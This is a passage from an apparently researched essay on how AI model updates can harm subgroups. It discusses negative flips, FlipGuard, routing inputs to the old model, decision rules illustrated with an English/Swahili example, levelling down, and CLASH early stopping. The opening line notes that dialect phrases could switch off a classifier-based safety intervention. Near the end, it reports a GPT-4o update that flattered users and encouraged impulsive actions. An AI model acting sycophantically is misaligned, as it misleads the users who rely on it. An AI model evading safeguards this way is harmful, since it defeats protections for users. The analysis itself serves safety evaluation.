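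The calculation assumes that the classifier's errors are unrelated to the intervention's effect. An attacker could break that assumption by switching the intervention off with a few dialect phrases added to an ordinary harmful request.

### Returning risky inputs to the old model

If the intervention is a new version of the model, the developer can keep the old version and send some inputs to it. Sheng and Lu, whose search for signals that predict negative flips is described earlier, tried this with the 10% of inputs that looked riskiest.

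| Update and test | Negative flips repaired | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 to Qwen2.5, school maths | 26.7% | −0.3 points |
| Llama 3 to 3.1, programming (MBPP) | 30.8% | 0.0 |
| Gemma 1.1 to 2, programming (HumanEval) | 29.4% | +1.8 |

Sending 10% of inputs back at random would have repaired about 10% of the flips, so the signals did better than chance. But the old model also got wrong some questions that the new one had answered correctly, and in two of the three cases this cancelled the gain. The improvement on HumanEval was three of 164 problems. Sheng and Lu also chose the signals after seeing the results, so a developer choosing in advance would probably do worse.

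Routing a whole subgroup is simpler when software can recognise it reliably. If an update worsens responses to Swahili prompts, the developer can keep answering them with the old model. But Swahili speakers then miss whatever the update improved, and the developer has to maintain two models.

### Retraining with a penalty for getting worse

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *FlipGuard*, built a check for negative flips into preference training. For DPO, the method adds a term to the usual loss:

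loss = DPO loss − γ · 1{flip} · log π(y|x)

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives to the preferred response y, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. The indicator 1{flip} is 1 if the original model gave y a probability higher than π(y|x) by more than a small margin, and 0 otherwise, so the penalty applies only to examples where the model has become worse than the original.

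Zhu and colleagues then used GPT-4 Turbo to compare each trained model's responses with the original model's. A flip means the original model's response was rated better, and a win means the trained model's was.

| Training data | Flips: DPO | Flips: with FlipGuard | Wins: DPO | Wins: with FlipGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (general) | 39.9% | 31.9% | 35.4% | 45.9% |
| HH-RLHF (helpfulness and harmlessness) | 32.2% | 28.3% | 50.0% | 44.1% |
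| CVALUES (safety and responsibility, in Chinese) | 53.6% | 28.0% | 28.7% | 51.4% |

Flips fell in all three rows, but more than a quarter of responses still got worse. On HH-RLHF, FlipGuard also reduced wins. The largest improvement was on CVALUES, where ordinary DPO had made more responses worse than better, a problem that would have been visible in the average anyway.

Much of the benefit came from staying close to the original model, not from detecting flips. Applying the same penalty to every example reduced flips on UltraFeedback to 32.2%, almost as low as with FlipGuard, though it produced fewer wins (41.5%). Both methods also limited the damage to school maths, an ability the training wasn't meant to change. DPO on UltraFeedback cut the model's maths score from 39.87 to 5.45, but the score was 24.72 with FlipGuard and 24.03 with the uniform penalty.

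Other methods add a component instead of changing the loss. *MUSCLE*, the 2024 paper on graded flips, trains an adapter that makes the new model more compatible with the old one. An earlier method for models that analyse sentence structure uses the new model to generate several answers and the old one to choose among them.

All these methods work on individual inputs. They could halve the total number of flips and leave the remainder concentrated in one dialect. To protect a subgroup, the developer would have to add a condition for each one:

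minimise the overall unsafe rate, subject to: unsafe rate in g ≤ original unsafe rate in g, for every subgroup g

Like worst-group training, this requires subgroup labels and enough examples from each subgroup for the limit to hold on new prompts.

### Three decision rules applied to one case

Suppose 90% of a product's prompts are in English and 10% in Swahili. A minor failure, such as an unnecessary refusal, counts as 1 point of harm, and a severe one, such as dangerous medical advice, counts as 20. The table gives failures and harm points per 1,000 prompts in each language.

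| Option | English: minor, severe | Swahili: minor, severe | English harm | Swahili harm | Average harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold | 100, 10 | 60, 2 | 300 | 100 | 280 |
| Deploy everywhere | 80, 2 | 80, 15 | 120 | 380 | 146 |
| Target, with some errors | 90, 3 | 80, 4 | 150 | 160 | 151 |
| Retrain under a limit | 100, 5 | 60, 2 | 200 | 100 | 190 |

A developer who wants the greatest total benefit would deploy the intervention everywhere, because that gives the lowest average, 146. The best argument for this rule is that a failure is equally bad whoever suffers it. Withholding the intervention also harms the English speakers who would have avoided a severe failure, and they are easy to overlook because nobody can identify them. If different interventions harm different groups, everyone may also be better off over time, but this argument fails if the same group is harmed repeatedly,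 as speakers of less common languages well might be.

Giving priority to the worst-off group favours targeting, because the language that does worse under targeting has less harm (160) than the language that does worse under any other option. Prioritarians, who hold that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, would support some version of this rule. The rule also prevents a large group's interests from overriding a small group's just because of its size. Applied strictly, though, it would allow a large loss for English speakers in return for a tiny gain for Swahili speakers, if Swahili speakers were worse off. It can also allow harm to a subgroup, as when targeting raises the Swahili figure from 100 to 160.

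If no group may end up worse off, the only options are retraining and withholding, and retraining is better. The argument for this rule is that the developer would otherwise cause a new harm to people who had been relying on the product. In *Should I Stop or Should I Go*, Adam, Yin and colleagues (2023) appeal to a similar principle in medical ethics, non-maleficence, to argue for stopping trials that harm any group. But the rule gives special protection to whatever version came first, even if that version favoured one group by accident. With enough subgroups, it would also block nearly every intervention.

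The weight given to severe failures can change the answer. Deploying everywhere raises the number of failures on Swahili prompts by about 50%, from 62 to 95, but when failures are weighted by severity, the harm on those prompts almost quadruples. If a severe failure counted as more than 45 minor ones, targeting would also have the lowest average harm, because it allows 3.1 severe failures per 1,000 prompts across the product, compared with 3.3 for deploying everywhere.

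### Levelling down

None of these rules requires equal results. A developer who wanted equal results could take the targeted option and then make the English responses slightly worse, so that both languages had 160 points of harm, but this would not help any Swahili speakers.

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that common fairness methods level down in this way by default. They imagine a system that misses more future lung cancers in Black patients than in white ones. Its developers can label more borderline Black patients as high-risk, which catches more cancers but also causes some false alarms. Once further false alarms become unacceptable, the developers can close the remaining gap only by relabeling some white patients as low-risk, which makes the system miss more of their cancers.

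Fairness methods can lower results for the better-off group because they usually look for the most accurate model that satisfies an equality condition. Changing a classifier's decisions loses the least accuracy in the cases it is least sure about, and both groups have such cases. Changing a few in each group therefore closes the gap with less loss of accuracy than only raising the worse-off group. Mittelstadt and colleagues ran examples based on the guides to two popular toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360. In both, the software narrowed the gap partly by lowering results for the better-off group.

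Of the three rules above, greatest total benefit rejects levelling down, because levelling down adds harm. The no-group-worse rule permits it as long as nobody falls below the original level. The worst-off rule neither favours nor rejects it, because the worst figure is 160 with or without it. The last two rules therefore need a tie-break in favour of less harm to the other group.

Mittelstadt and colleagues propose setting a minimum acceptable standard for every group instead of requiring equality. In the example, the developer could allow at most five severe failures per 1,000 prompts in any language, but would have to justify that number. This limit rules out withholding the intervention (10 in English) and deploying it everywhere (15 in Swahili). Of the two remaining options, targeting has the lower average harm. Choosing the option with the lowest total harm within such a limit seems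 a sensible default for safety work, because it stops many small gains from outweighing a few dangerous failures.

### Stopping a live experiment early

Some harms appear only after release, when a developer tests a change on part of its live traffic. Companies and medical researchers often check experiments partway through and stop them if the average result is bad enough. Adam and colleagues simulated trials with 2,000 participants and one check at the halfway point. The treatment raised a measure of harm by one standard deviation in a tenth of the participants and had no effect on the rest. A standard test stopped fewer than 20% of these trials.

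With 1,000 participants at the check, the average effect is 0.1 standard deviations and its standard error is about 0.063. The effect is therefore only about 1.6 standard errors from zero, short of the 2.37 the test requires. But among the 100 or so people in the harmed group, the effect is about five standard errors from zero.

Their method, CLASH, tries to find that group as the experiment runs. It first estimates the treatment's effect on each participant from other participants' data, using a causal forest or a similar method. It then gives the participant a weight

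w = 1 − Φ((δ − τ̂) / SE)

where τ̂ is the estimated effect, SE is its standard error, δ is the smallest harm that matters, and Φ converts a z-score to a probability. If δ is 2 points and SE is 5, a participant with an estimated harm of 15 points gets a weight of about 0.995, and one with an estimated benefit of 10 points gets about 0.01. An ordinary stopping test on the weighted data then mostly reflects the people whom the treatment seems to harm.

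Adam and colleagues applied CLASH to a technology company's test of a software update on 500,000 users in eight regions. The update clearly worsened users' experience in one region, slightly worsened it in three and improved it in two. CLASH stopped the test after 40,000 users, while the standard method, which uses the average effect, stopped it after 60,000. The harm was also visible in the average, so CLASH's advantage here was an earlier warning. CLASH performed poorly in simulations with only 200 participants or with 500 recorded characteristics.

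When CLASH warns that an intervention is harming a group, Adam and colleagues suggest stopping for everyone if the harm is serious, stopping only for that group if it is milder, and continuing if the likely benefit is far greater than the harm. If the developer stops only for the harmed group, later data will contain too few treated people from that group, so the developer has to give extra weight to its members who were treated earlier when calculating the final average.

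### What developers report

*Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy*, OpenAI's account of an April 2025 ChatGPT update, shows how a company can override a warning when average results are good. The update to GPT-4o made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. Offline tests looked good, and users in a small live test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and launched the update anyway. It began reversing the update three days later. The account gives no results by type of user or conversation, so it is not evidence about harm to a subgroup.

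A report that compares groups can still hide harm to one of them. Mittelstadt and colleagues point out that fairness reports tend to reduce the results for two groups to a single number, the gap between them. In the English and Swahili example, targeting narrows the gap from 200 points to 10 and cuts the average from 280 to 151, even though harm on Swahili prompts rises from 100 to 160. To show that increase, the developer has to publish each group's result with and without the intervention.
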